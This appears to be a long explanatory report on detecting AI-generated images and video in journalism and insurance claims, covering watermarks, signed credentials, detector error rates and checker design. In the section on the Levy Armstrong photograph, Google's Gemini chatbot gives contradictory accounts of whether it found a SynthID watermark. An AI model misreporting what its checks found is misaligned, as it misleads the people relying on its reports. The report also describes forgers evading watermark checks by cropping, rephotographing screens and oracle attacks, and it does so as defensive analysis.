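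While waiting for a reply, reporters try to locate the scene by comparing the bridge, road signs and hills with satellite images and street-level photographs. When a storm surge burst through the doors of a Hong Kong hotel in September 2025, BBC Verify identified the hotel by matching a chandelier in the video to pictures of the interior. Weather reports and the angle of shadows help establish when the footage was filmed.

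Reporters also run frames through reverse image search engines to look for earlier copies. The search found none for the Hong Kong video, which BBC Verify took as a sign that the footage was new. This inference also relies on an absence, and AFP warns that a search can fail because the image is not in the index or because someone has flipped it. Finding no match is still fairly good evidence that footage isn't recycled, since a dramatic old clip has usually left copies online, but it is poor evidence that a video isn't AI-generated, because a video generated this morning has no earlier copies either.

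Each check therefore catches some kinds of fake and misses others. For the bridge video, the likely results are:

| Check | Old clip of another flood | Clip generated by AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the original file | The man probably can't supply one | He may send a fake saved on his phone |
| Location | Landmarks do not match | Landmarks may match if he started from a photo of the real bridge |
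| Weather and shadows | Often wrong for the day | Wrong if he gave them no thought |
| Earlier copies | Often finds the original | Finds nothing |
| Other people's footage | Nobody else filmed this collapse | Nobody else filmed this collapse |
| AI watermark | Finds nothing | Finds a mark only if the tool added one that survived and the checker can read it |

Comparing a video with other people's footage of the same event is the most useful check in the table, because it works against both kinds of fake. After federal officers killed two people in Minneapolis, journalists at the Minnesota Star Tribune lined up bystander videos using the spikes that each gunshot left in the sound. A faker would have to invent several witnesses' videos that agreed to a fraction of a second. The journalists also followed an officer from one video to another by his haircut, but they lost sight of him for a few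 frames, so they did not report that he had left the scene.

Software that looks for traces of editing or synthesis has a smaller role. AFP does not let its fact-checkers rely on an AI-detection tool without other checks. The British charity Full Fact doesn't routinely use such tools, and writes in *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* (2025) that it has not found them reliable. NewsGuard tested five detectors on real images that it had lightly retouched. Hive and Sightengine flagged 27% as AI-generated, while ScamAI flagged 93%. A news desk that trusted ScamAI could reject a genuine photograph because the witness had brightened it.

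### Why the check usually finds nothing

An editor can expect to find no watermark or credential in nearly every case. The man's phone probably did not sign the bridge video, and if it did, the social network probably removed the credential. Genuine videos and old clips with false captions have no AI watermark, and an AI video may lack one too.

Suppose a newsroom receives 100 videos said to show a flood. Eighty are genuine, fifteen show other floods and five are AI-generated. If the checker finds a mark in two of the five, 80 of the remaining 98 videos are genuine, which raises the genuine share from 80% to 82%. These figures are invented, but AFP says much of its work still concerns simpler methods than AI, especially old images used out of context. The proportion of AI fakes is higher in some stories. In the Iran war of 2026, about two dozen X accounts that regularly posted AI-generated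 content gained more than a billion views, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue.

Published guidance agrees that a missing mark does not prove an image is genuine. Advice for readers from the Associated Press, published in The Star as *It’s International Fact-Checking Day. Refresh your AI identification skills* (2026), reports the Iran research and warns that people can easily remove visible watermarks. An older checklist from First Draft (2015), a group that trained journalists in verification, applies the same rule to the date and camera details that phones write into files. A photo sent anonymously without those details gets the lowest rating for when it was taken. To raise the rating, a reporter needs positive evidence, such as matching weather or other witnesses' pictures.

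The check is still worth making because a positive result can stop a mistake. In September 2025 the Times, the Sun, the Mirror, the Daily Express and MailOnline published one or both of two pictures that supposedly showed earthquake damage in Afghanistan. According to Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025), Google Lens labelled both "made with Google AI". The outlets removed them after Full Fact got in touch. MailOnline said the pictures had come from an established Afghan news website. Its staff had apparently relied on that newsroom's judgement when a one-minute search would have flagged the pictures.

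### Three answers about one photograph

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture on X of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong weeping as an officer led her away under arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. Reporters at the American news site The Intercept asked Google's Gemini chatbot to check the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's version for a SynthID watermark. According to The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026), Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on those answers.

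Google then told the reporters that it could not reproduce the result, so they asked Gemini again. This time Gemini didn't mention SynthID and called the weeping picture "an authentic photograph" in which Levy Armstrong looked stoic. That description fits Noem's version, so Gemini may have confused the two pictures. Less than an hour later, Gemini answered that SynthID showed the weeping picture "was not made with Google AI", but that it could not rule out other companies' tools.

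Google never explained the discrepancy. Either Gemini first reported a watermark that wasn't there, or it later missed one that was. The Intercept could not tell which, because it had no independent way to read SynthID marks. It had also not saved the exact wording of its first question, which Google repeatedly requested. A news desk that uses a chatbot to check media should save the question, the file and the answer each time. Google has since opened SynthID.com, so reporters can now compare Gemini's answer with the site's.

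Only Gemini's last answer reported a check that found no watermark, and that answer may have been correct. But the picture had been altered, so an editor who took "not made with Google AI" to mean "authentic" would have published a doctored photograph. Gemini made a worse error when it earlier called the picture authentic, because it gave no sign then of having searched for a watermark.

Ordinary reporting was enough to show that the picture had been altered. Noem had posted an earlier copy, and Jordan Kushner, a lawyer for Levy Armstrong, told The Intercept (2026) that he saw the arrest and that she was not crying. The White House did not dispute that it had altered the picture, and said "the memes will continue". The next day Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). This case was unusually easy because Noem, a cabinet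 member, had published the original. Without her post, reporters would have needed Kushner's account or the video to expose the alteration.

### Cropped images and old footage

In July 2026 Reuters generated 40 pictures with Meta's Muse Image and uploaded them to Meta's own checker, which recognised them all. After Reuters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their size, the checker missed 55%, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. EBU Spotlight reports that Meta responded that the tool was a preview and that a heavy crop could remove the signal.

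The test shows why an editor needs to know a file's history. Suppose a picture is either a real photograph or a Muse Image fake. The checker missed none of 40 uncropped fakes, so its true miss rate for them is probably below about 7%, and finding no watermark favors a real photograph by a likelihood ratio of at least 14. For a cropped picture the ratio is 1.8. Pictures that reach a newsroom through social media have often been cropped, and editors may not know it. EBU Spotlight also saw SynthID's checker fail on a photo of a screen displaying a Google AI image, and a forger can take such a photo in seconds.

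In summer 2026 OpenAI's checker accepted only still images and audio, so journalists tried uploading screenshots of videos. Finding no signal in a screenshot is even weaker evidence that the video is authentic, because taking the screenshot may have removed the signal.

A detector can also correctly find no tampering in footage that is presented with a false story. In November 2025 screenshots circulated that supposedly showed Thai soldiers planting bombs near the Cambodian border at night. A journalist at BBC Verify ran them through a fake-image detector, which found no sign of tampering. The journalist kept looking and found that both came from stock footage. One clip, filmed in Israel, had been on a stock site since 2019, and the other since 2021. The detector was probably right that nobody had manipulated the images.

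### What readers believe about a news photograph

Readers may doubt a photograph even after it has been verified. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site that publishes academics. Some saw the original news agency photograph, and others a close copy made with OpenAI's DALL·E. Half of each group also saw a line naming the photographer or stating that AI had made the picture. Participants chose whether to receive the site's newsletter, then answered a yes-or-no question about whether the image was AI-generated.

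| Picture | Said it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI picture, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI picture with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without a caption, participants called the real photograph AI-generated slightly more often than they did the AI picture, so their suspicion did not help them tell the two apart. Nearly half of those shown the AI label still answered that the image was not AI-generated. Some probably missed or forgot the caption. The question had no "unsure" option, which pushed people who had no idea to guess.

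Neither the type of picture nor the caption detectably changed average demand for the newsletter. But people who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that believing an image is AI-generated lowers demand. Their design supports this only in part, because they randomized the pictures but not the beliefs. People who already distrust the news may be quicker both to suspect AI and to refuse a newsletter. When the researchers used only the differences in belief that their labels had produced, the estimated effect on demand was still negative, but too imprecise to show that there was one. The effect on how people rated the site's quality was clearer.

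The study used one picture and one well-regarded outlet, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. They suggest that a credit line does little to prevent mistaken suspicion. It lowered such suspicion by 4.3 points, which could be due to chance. If each reader it reassured became 10 points more likely to subscribe, overall sign-ups would rise by less than half a point.

### Publishers that sign their own output

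Some publishers now attach a cryptographic signature, which is harder to fake than a credit line. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening bulletins every day since September 2025, and IPTC calls it the first news provider to do so routinely. IPTC also keeps a list of verified publishers that includes AFP, Deutsche Welle and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Signing helps most against forgers who put a broadcaster's logo on a fake report.

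The signature identifies the publisher of the bulletin but does not authenticate the footage in it. IPTC lists publishers without judging the quality or truth of what they publish. If the five British outlets had signed their earthquake coverage, the fake pictures would have carried valid signatures from real newspapers. Readers would have known for certain who had made the mistake, which is useful for accountability, but the signatures would not have prevented it.

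Signed news can also reach readers without its signature. Simmons and Winograd, who work for the watermarking company Verance, describe a viewer who records an evening bulletin from the cable that feeds a television and posts a 20-second clip. The cable carries only pictures and sound, so the clip has no signed record. In *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024), they propose adding a watermark that changes as the broadcast goes on. Software could use it to find the matching part of a signed copy and show the viewer the original. A reader can already find the original of a France Télévisions clip by hand, because the broadcaster keeps its signed bulletins on a public page.

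Signing is easier for large organisations. IPTC estimates that an identity certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of the cost to come from fitting the signing system into a newsroom's production process. Tami Hoffman of the British news producer ITN told Pennington (2025), a trade journalist, that the upfront resources needed were "holding a lot of newsrooms back". A small site could probably afford the certificate but might have nobody to install the system.

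To join the list, a publisher must also have a certificate authority confirm that it is a real organisation registered in a supported jurisdiction, under the policy that IPTC updated on 2 November 2026. Outlets in exile, or those that their governments refuse to register, may struggle to meet this requirement. An outlet also cannot qualify through a certificate that a supplier uses to sign for several clients, which prevents all of that supplier's customers from becoming verified publishers automatically. IPTC acknowledges that the rules are "potentially restrictive" during the early rollout.

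These barriers matter mainly if readers come to distrust unsigned media, as IPTC thinks they may. A local site with an accurate report could then look less trustworthy than a large publisher with a careless one. Participants in Adena and colleagues' study doubted a real photograph for reasons other than a missing signature, and a campaign telling readers to look for signatures could give them another reason.

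Witnesses also have a safety reason not to sign their footage. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, warns that metadata trails, certificates and identity records can expose the people behind a video. It counts journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers among those most at risk. Someone who films police violence may be safer sending a newsroom an unsigned copy.

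A newsroom can publish a video under its own signature, which shows readers who vouched for it but not who filmed it. The signature deserves their trust only if the newsroom has contacted the source, confirmed the place and time, and looked for other footage. If it signs a stranger's video because a checker found no watermark, it gives readers false assurance.

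## Insurance claims supported by photographs and documents

Unlike a newsroom, which can turn down a stranger's video, an insurer has to answer every claim, often without sending anyone to look at the damage. VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026), a vendor's audit of fraud statistics from 18 countries, attributes the decline in site visits to productivity. An appraiser completes three or four estimates a day when travelling to damaged cars, and fifteen to twenty when working from customers' photographs. By 2017 the American insurer Allstate was assessing about half of all drivable cars from photographs. It had cut handling time from between five and seven days to 24 hours and replaced more than 500 field adjuster roles.

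An adjuster who inspected a car in person could see that the damage was on that car, in that place, on that day, none of which a photograph establishes by itself. VentaVid found no published assessment of what insurers lost when they gave up these visits, perhaps because few people had thought of them as a fraud check.

### From photograph to payment

Suppose the woman with the storm-damaged roof is only now making her claim. She uploads three photographs, a roofer's estimate and an invoice for a tarpaulin. Insurers' systems differ, but an automated one might work like this:

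1. Software extracts names, dates and amounts from the documents and checks that the policy covers storms.
2. A vision model classifies the damage. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025), which applied such models to pictures of damaged cars, adds that they can give a preliminary estimate of severity and repair cost.
3. Screening software compares the photographs with those from earlier claims, reads the date and location in their metadata, and may search for traces of editing or an AI watermark.
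4. A set of rules combines these results with the amount claimed, and sends the claim to payment, to a claims handler or to fraud investigators.

SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* describes a screening stage the software company built for an insurer facing a surge of fraudulent receipts. The stage combines image analysis, text recognition and a language model, and runs before anyone uses the images in a claims decision.

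A metadata check is most useful when it finds a contradiction. VentaVid repeats a detection vendor's account of European motorists who used AI to add scratches to old pictures of bumpers. The files were timestamped years before the alleged collisions, and the insurers declined the claims. Missing metadata is far less informative, because sending a picture through WhatsApp can remove it. Nobody has published a figure for how many claim photographs arrive without metadata.

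### How "no flag" becomes "pay"

Suppose the last stage includes a rule that pays any claim under £2,000 with no fraud indicators. The manager who approved it was thinking of indicators such as a policy bought the week before, or a photograph that had already appeared in another claim. An engineer later adds a watermark check, which sets an indicator if it finds a mark and leaves the field blank if it finds none or cannot open the file. A fake from a generator that adds no marks now goes to payment with a record that its image was checked. The system is treating a missing watermark as evidence that the damage is real, although nobody decided that it should.

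The effect grows if the insurer relaxes other controls because it now screens images. It might raise the limit to £5,000, or tell handlers to open only the photographs that the software flags. Verisk, a data company that sells image forensics, surveyed 300 American claims managers and executives for its *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026). Asked how they defend against manipulated media, 44% said they rely on manual review. Half of that group review every submission, and 42% review only suspicious or high-risk ones. Going by those answers, a person checks the authenticity of every submission at only about 22% of the insurers.

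A risk model trained on past claims can perpetuate the error. If an unmarked fake photograph passes and the insurer pays, it records the claim as genuine. The next model trained on those records learns that unmarked photographs nearly always come from honest people.

Fakes that pass are also rarely challenged by someone who knows the facts. SAS's *The new face of insurance fraud* describes an Airbnb guest whose host billed her more than £12,000 for a stained mattress and a cracked table. She objected that the host had altered the photographs, and Airbnb eventually agreed, apologised and refunded nearly £4,300. She knew the apartment's condition because she had stayed there, but an insurer paying for a roof has no such witness.

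### What insurers have counted

British insurers regularly publish fraud figures, but these cover every kind of detected fraud and don't count fabricated images separately. *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts* (Hughes, 2026) reports the industry total from the Association of British Insurers, and *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) reports Zurich's. Aviva (2026) and Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* give those companies' totals.

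| Body | Period | Claims | Value | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association of British Insurers | 2025 | 93,900 | £1.34bn | Detected claims fraud across the industry |
| Aviva, with Direct Line | 2025 | Over 18,400 | £233m | "Suspect" claims |
| Zurich UK | 12 months to autumn 2026 | 4,359 | £109.3m | Casualty, motor and property claims |
| Admiral | 2025 | Not given | £86.8m | Motor, home and travel claims |

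According to VentaVid, the industry total includes a claim only if the evidence makes fraud more likely than not and the claim led to an outcome such as a refusal, a prosecution or an admission. The total value is the amount claimants asked for, which may be more than insurers would have paid. A fake that passed every check counts as an honest claim, so the total rises when insurers get better at catching fraud as well as when fraud increases. Admiral attributes part of its 71% rise in 2025 to better detection.

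Aviva reports a growing number of claims supported by AI-generated images and manipulated documents, especially in motor insurance. Admiral's examples include a designer watch that an AI filter had made to look damaged, a damaged car resubmitted with a different number plate, and pictures of broken luggage taken from the internet. A watermark check might have flagged the watch image, but it would find nothing in the luggage pictures if they were ordinary photographs. According to the ABI, exaggerated loss was the most common type of fraud in 2024, accounting for £466m, or 40% of that year's total. A claimant can exaggerate a loss by submitting a genuine photograph with an inflated repair bill.

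The figures cited for AI fraud are much weaker. VentaVid traced the statistic that 20% to 30% of insurance claims contain AI-altered media to two blog posts, both citing a third company's publication that is no longer available. A "300% rise in deepfake claims" began as an Allianz UK figure about people using photo-editing apps on genuine pictures and documents. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Gen AI Fuels Insurance Fraud Arms Race* repeats an estimate from the reinsurer Gen Re that "AI-enhanced" fraud cases in the US rose from under 20,000 in 2022 to over 80,000 in 2025, without explaining how Gen Re counted them. In Verisk's survey, 66% of insurers said digital media fraud often or very often goes undetected, but this can only be their impression.

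Sweden's insurers found manipulated receipts or images in 5% of the claims they rejected in 2022. In 2023 Verisk searched 768,000 American claim images and found 1,967 duplicates, or 0.26%, including one photograph that appeared in 44 claims. The head of counter-fraud at Australia's insurance trade body told Insurance Business, in *Sword of Damocles falls*, that recycled damage photographs are a more pressing problem than deepfakes. An insurer may find the original of a recycled photograph by checking other insurers' files.

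Published accounts of failed fakes do not give a watermark as the reason they were caught. Auto Express describes a van driver who sent the insurer LV= a doctored picture of a bumper and an invoice for over £1,000, while the unedited photograph was still on the driver's social media. A Norwegian insurer noticed that a pair of glasses had three arms. Insurers may prefer to publicise clumsy fakes, so these cases reveal little about how they catch competent ones.

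### Ten thousand claims

The rates in this example are assumed because nobody has published the real ones. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims with photographs, and 200 of them (2%) rely on fabricated images. A watermark check catches a fifth of the fabricated images and never flags a genuine one. It flags 40 claims, leaving 160 fakes among the other 9,960. Fakes make up 1.6% of the unflagged claims, down from 2% of all claims. Finding no watermark has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 in favor of authenticity.

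The check is still worth having because it catches 40 fakes at almost no cost, but how the insurer handles the other 9,960 claims matters more. Suppose handlers who look at a photograph and its paperwork catch 30% of the fakes they see, whether or not the software has already removed some.

| Process | Fakes caught | Fakes paid |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers look at every claim, with no software check | 60 | 140 |
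| The software checks every claim, and the insurer pays whatever it does not flag | 40 | 160 |
| The software checks every claim, and handlers look at the rest | 88 | 112 |

Adding the check to the handlers' work cuts the number of fakes paid from 140 to 112, while replacing the handlers with the check raises it to 160. An insurer might still replace them for small claims, because reading 10,000 files may cost more than paying 20 extra fakes. That can be a sensible decision, but the reason is that 98% of the claims were honest to begin with, and the check raises that share by less than half a percentage point among the claims paid.

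The figures would also change once fraudsters learned what the software looks for. Suppose the number of fakes doubles to 400 and the check now catches only 5% of them. It flags 20 fakes and misses 380, so 3.8% of unflagged claims are fake. The fraud team would report half as many flags, which a manager could easily mistake for a fall in fraud.

The number of false alarms depends on how honest people edit their pictures. In Verisk's survey of 1,000 American consumers, 52% thought it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, and 41% accepted repairing a blurry photograph. If 5% of the 9,800 honest claimants used an AI tool that left a mark, the check would flag 490 of them as well as the 40 fakes, and more than nine in ten flagged claims would come from honest people.

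### Honest claimants without a credential

Insurers can also make the opposite error and suspect an honest photograph because it has no credential. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reports that the investigations director of a British firm that assesses claims for insurers is concerned about genuine footage being dismissed as AI-generated. Hughes (2026), in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, raises a related problem as more people use generative AI to help with their claims. In a Verisk survey, 36% of consumers worried that an insurer would deny a legitimate claim because it had mistakenly flagged a document or photograph.

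In the example, suppose 5% of honest claimants' photographs arrive with a readable credential and no fakes do. An insurer that treated every photograph without one as suspect would question 9,310 honest claimants along with the 200 who sent fakes. Of those questioned, 2.1% would have sent a fake, barely above the 2.0% among all claimants.

A missing signature is weak grounds for suspicion, and the law limits how an insurer may act on it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. In the United States, a model law that most states have adopted in some form lists refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation as an unfair claims practice. An insurer that refused a claim only because a file had no signature would have trouble showing that it had investigated reasonably.

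A claimant has to show that she suffered a loss her policy covers, and an insurer that alleges fraud has to prove it, in England on the balance of probabilities. If she sends photographs of a damaged roof, the insurer may therefore say they are not enough and ask for her roofer's phone number, but it may not treat a missing credential as proof that she lied. Weather records and damage to her neighbours' roofs would support her claim much more than a printout that reads "no AI watermark found".

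Under the Insurance Act 2015, a British insurer can refuse all of a fraudulent claim, including the part that was true. Admiral quotes a warning from the Insurance Fraud Bureau that anyone caught may go on a shared register, which makes future cover very hard to get. But the UK Supreme Court held in *Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling* (2016) that a lie does not defeat a claim that would have been just as valid without it. The ship's owners in that case had told their insurers an untrue story about an engine-room flood. A homeowner who lost her photograph of a real hole and had an AI system recreate the image might therefore keep her right to payment in England, though she would have given the insurer good reason to doubt the rest of her account.

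Duties to pay promptly also make automatic payment attractive, because each extra question delays honest claimants. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, warns insurers against overcorrecting in ways that significantly slow or wrongly deny legitimate claims. Insurers can reduce the conflict between paying promptly and checking claims by asking for evidence that honest claimants can supply quickly.

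### Photographs taken inside the insurer's app

An insurer can have the claimant take the pictures in an app that the insurer controls. A typical app opens the phone's camera, refuses pictures from the gallery, records the time and location, signs each image and uploads it directly. The insurer then doesn't have to guess what happened to the file before it arrived. If the app works and its keys are secure, a valid signature ties the picture to a particular phone and time.

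A signature from any app cannot rule out staged damage or show when the damage happened. The woman would use the app after reporting the storm, so her pictures would look the same if the shingles had blown off last winter. A signed photograph of an invoice does not show that the roofer wrote the invoice or that its contents are true.

A claimant can also point the camera at a fake, as the landlord could have done with a video playing on a screen. *What to Know About Digital Watermarks and Identity Verification*, by Microblink, which sells identity checks, notes that fraudsters can do the same with a synthetic document, displayed or printed. The app would sign the new picture, which might no longer contain the generator's watermark. Faking a roof this way takes more effort, because the insurer can ask for a wide shot that includes the street.

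Because the insurer knows that its app signs every picture, a missing signature is worth asking about, as it would be for police body camera footage. But the reason may be innocent. Some claimants have no suitable phone, stolen items can't be photographed, and a homeowner may have repaired the roof to keep the rain out before receiving the link to the app.

Debevoise lists checks that are harder for a forger to prepare for. An adjuster can ask for several pictures from different angles and distances, with an object of known size in the frame, or make a live video call and direct the claimant to pan and zoom. A forger with one convincing image of a damaged roof would then have to fake other views of it at short notice. Debevoise also suggests more in-person visits, where an adjuster can climb up to look for tool marks where the shingles came away and check whether neighboring houses lost any.

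## Designs that avoid false assurance

An insurer whose own app signs every photograph knows when a signature should be there, but someone who uploads a stranger's picture to a public checker has to guess why it found nothing. Designers can make conclusions drawn from a missing watermark or credential more reliable by marking more media, making the marks more durable or improving detection. They can also discourage people from drawing those conclusions. These aims can conflict, because a more thorough search gives people more reason to trust an empty result.

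### What a checker displays when it finds nothing

The easiest fix is to change what the results page shows when a checker finds no mark. A plain account of what the checker searched for stays within what the search found. A green tick goes further by treating the lack of an AI mark as proof of authenticity, and an estimate such as "unlikely to be AI" depends on how often marks survive, which the user cannot see.

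Google mostly presents results plainly on SynthID.com. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, the site gives one of two results, "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". Its front page carries the warning "This is not a general AI detector" and names the four companies whose marks it reads. Google adds in its FAQ that an empty result does not entirely rule out AI and that users should collect more than one piece of evidence. But the "unlikely" that the site displayed for Gizmodo's Grok fake applied only to Google's partners, and a hurried reader could easily miss that limit.

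A verifier needs more than two possible results, because "watermark not detected" seems to cover both an intact file, in which a watermark would have shown up, and a badly compressed one, in which it might not. Gao and colleagues argue that a verifier should be able to abstain, and that its makers should declare what it observes, what an attacker could have changed and which assertion it tests. For the WhatsApp copy of the roof photograph, a result written that way might read: "We searched a compressed copy for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao and found none. This search cannot find pictures made with other AI tools or changed with ordinary editing software."

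A stricter design would report only positive findings. A browser could put an icon on pictures in which it finds an AI mark and show nothing on the rest. This resembles the partly labelled feeds in the experiments, where people trusted unlabelled posts slightly more, so a missing icon can still mislead. Pennycook and colleagues removed a similar effect for headlines by adding "Verified" labels, but a provenance checker can't truthfully call an unmarked picture "Verified". When someone asks a checker about a picture, it therefore seems better to state what the check covers than to show nothing.

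The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) lets companies decide how to word a result when a check finds no watermark or credential. Signatories must present results clearly and indicate whether metadata, a watermark or some other technique produced them. The code treats a system as effective when people can understand its results, and it calls for a user-based assessment, but studies with panels of users are optional. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, so a later version could include a rule on wording.

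Signatories must also let users download a digitally signed result that includes a hash of the file, an identifier for the detector and the time. This would have helped The Intercept, which could not reconstruct its first exchange with Gemini. It would also give the landlord in the eviction case an official-looking document recording that a detector found nothing in his video. The code does not require the signed result to state the detector's scope. Including that statement in the signed file would stop the landlord from cropping it out.

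### Showing the public only high-confidence results

Microsoft's researchers examined a design in which an online AI service signs each file it makes, hides an identifying number in it as a watermark, and stores its fingerprint. The watermark and the fingerprint both point to a stored copy of the signed record. A checker can follow each route to a record and compare the exact hash there with the hash of the file being checked.

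The credential check has three possible outcomes, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each. Young and colleagues list 60 combinations that attacks or errors could produce, and sort them into five states.

| State | What the checker found | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media validates | The file carries its signed record, and the hash matches | 16 | High |
| Match | The attached record is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches | 4 | High |
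| Possible match | Only the fingerprint leads to a record whose hash matches, so a person should compare the files | 8 | Low |
| Media modified | A signal leads to a record, but the hash differs | 10 | Low |
| Indeterminate | The checks find nothing usable, disagree or cannot reach a record | 22 | Low, or none |

None of the five states is "authentic". The highest means that the file is the one the signer issued, and that file may be listed in the signed record as AI-made. When a file has no credential, no detectable watermark and no matching fingerprint, the state is "indeterminate" and the confidence entry is "cannot be asserted". Young and colleagues add "probable watermark removal" beside that row. The note makes sense only for a file that came from the service, because a photograph from an old phone would fall in the same row although nobody had removed anything. Young and colleagues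 acknowledge that most files will end up there until Content Credentials are more common.

They advise toolmakers to consider showing the public only the two high-confidence states, which cover 20 of the 60 combinations, and making the weaker signals available to forensic investigators. One reason is an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to erase a trivial detail from a genuine photograph of an event, then circulates the result to discredit the original. A checker that reads only the watermark would label the picture as AI, while one that reads the signed record can show a thumbnail of the original and the area that changed.

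This caution makes fakes harder to spot. An exact hash changes when WhatsApp compresses a picture, so even a readable watermark on a shared copy leads to a low-confidence result. Suppose 90% of fakes get watermarks, a detector can read 90% of those after sharing, and one shared copy in ten is still exact. If the checker reports every watermark it finds, an empty result is 5.3 times as likely for an authentic picture as for a fake. If it reports only exact matches, the ratio falls to 1.1, and the public never sees most of the AI watermarks that survived sharing. Showing those watermarks with a warning that the file has changed would keep most of their value. Young and colleagues allow this, as long as users can clearly tell weak results from strong ones.

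They also expect people to grow more sceptical of media without provenance, and suggest that checkers may then need to show "cannot be asserted" openly. They leave user studies to later work. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, which summarises their findings, lists display as a research direction.

### One detector for several makers

A shared detector makes it safer to assume that a check would find a watermark if one were present. Until SynthID.com opened to the public, someone with a picture of unknown origin had to try Google's and OpenAI's checkers separately. The site does not yet read every SynthID mark. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners, but at its opening the site read only Google's marks and those of three partners. Support for Apple is coming soon, according to Simons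 (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*.

The EU code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a standard interface that passes a query to each company's detector, build a joint detector that other signatories may join, or add a public signpost to the content that indicates which detector to use. They may also use another method that works comparably well. Of these options, a signpost gives the weakest basis for drawing a conclusion when no watermark is found. If an edit destroys the signpost and the software stops looking, it will miss a watermark that is still readable. Software that queries every detector avoids this problem but costs more to run.

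Most of the gain comes from the last few makers to join. Suppose 80% of fakes still carry a mark when someone checks them, and a detector finds every mark it can read. If it can read 30% of the marks in circulation, an empty result has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 in favor of authenticity. The ratio rises only to 1.9 if the detector can read 60% of them, but to 5 if it can read them all.

The main objection to a public detector is that a forger can use it too, altering a fake and uploading it again until it passes. Young and colleagues call this an oracle attack. They suggest using several watermarks or separate keys, so that an operator could keep one mark that the public detector does not test. Rijo reports that Google makes users sign in, caps their daily checks, bans bulk checking by software and keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours. The signature might help Google notice someone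 testing near-identical files, but a forger could wait a day between uploads. By the time a lawyer asked whether the landlord had tested his video there, the record would be gone. Keeping it for years would help the court but would also create a history of what journalists and abuse victims had checked. The EU code requires companies to delete uploaded content immediately and lets them keep only minimal data for security.

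Google avoided some of this risk at first by opening its detector only to early testers and to journalists, media professionals and researchers on a waiting list, according to its announcement, *SynthID Detector*. That would have shut out the tenant, who needs to check one video. A limit on the number of checks would suit her but not an insurer's claims department. OpenAI excludes commercial fraud prevention from its programme for higher limits. The code guarantees free, unlimited access to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society, but it does not mention insurers. Signatories with under a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee, so an insurer might eventually buy access from them.

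### Signing at capture

When a decision matters enough, an organisation can require positive evidence of authenticity, such as a digital signature, instead of relying on the absence of a watermark or credential. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for signatures on footage from police body cameras, dashcams and public security cameras, according to Government Technology's *Keeping Deepfakes Out of Court May Take Shared Effort*. A police force chooses its own cameras and can keep the original files, so it can control whether footage is signed and whether the signatures survive. Signing is also spreading among consumer devices. The Pixel 10 signs photographs, and 9to5Google reports that Google is bringing signed video to the Pixel 8 and later models.

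A signature is only as reliable as the device that adds it. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who strips the marks from an AI image, takes a screen capture of it, and signs the capture with a stolen certificate and a false statement that a camera took it. The forgery validates until somebody reports the theft and the certificate is removed from the trusted list. They conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results, because its owner may be able to tamper with the signing software. Phones are easier to secure, since they can detect when an owner has removed the built-in restrictions. Personal computers are the hardest, because an administrator can replace almost any program. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, a signing certificate can reflect how secure the device is. This helps only if checkers display it, and there is no settled guidance on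 how they should.

Signatures can also expose the photographer. Kherraz notes that if each camera has its own key, somebody could gather every published picture signed with that key and work out who took them. If many cameras share a key, it can't single out one photographer, but a thief who extracts it casts doubt on pictures from all of those cameras. Kherraz prefers to give each device a set of keys and have it pick one at random for each picture. A photographer with 1,000 published pictures and 100 keys would then have about ten pictures under each key, which is better, but ten pictures from one neighbourhood could still identify someone. Google's Pixel 10 removes that link by using a new key for every picture.

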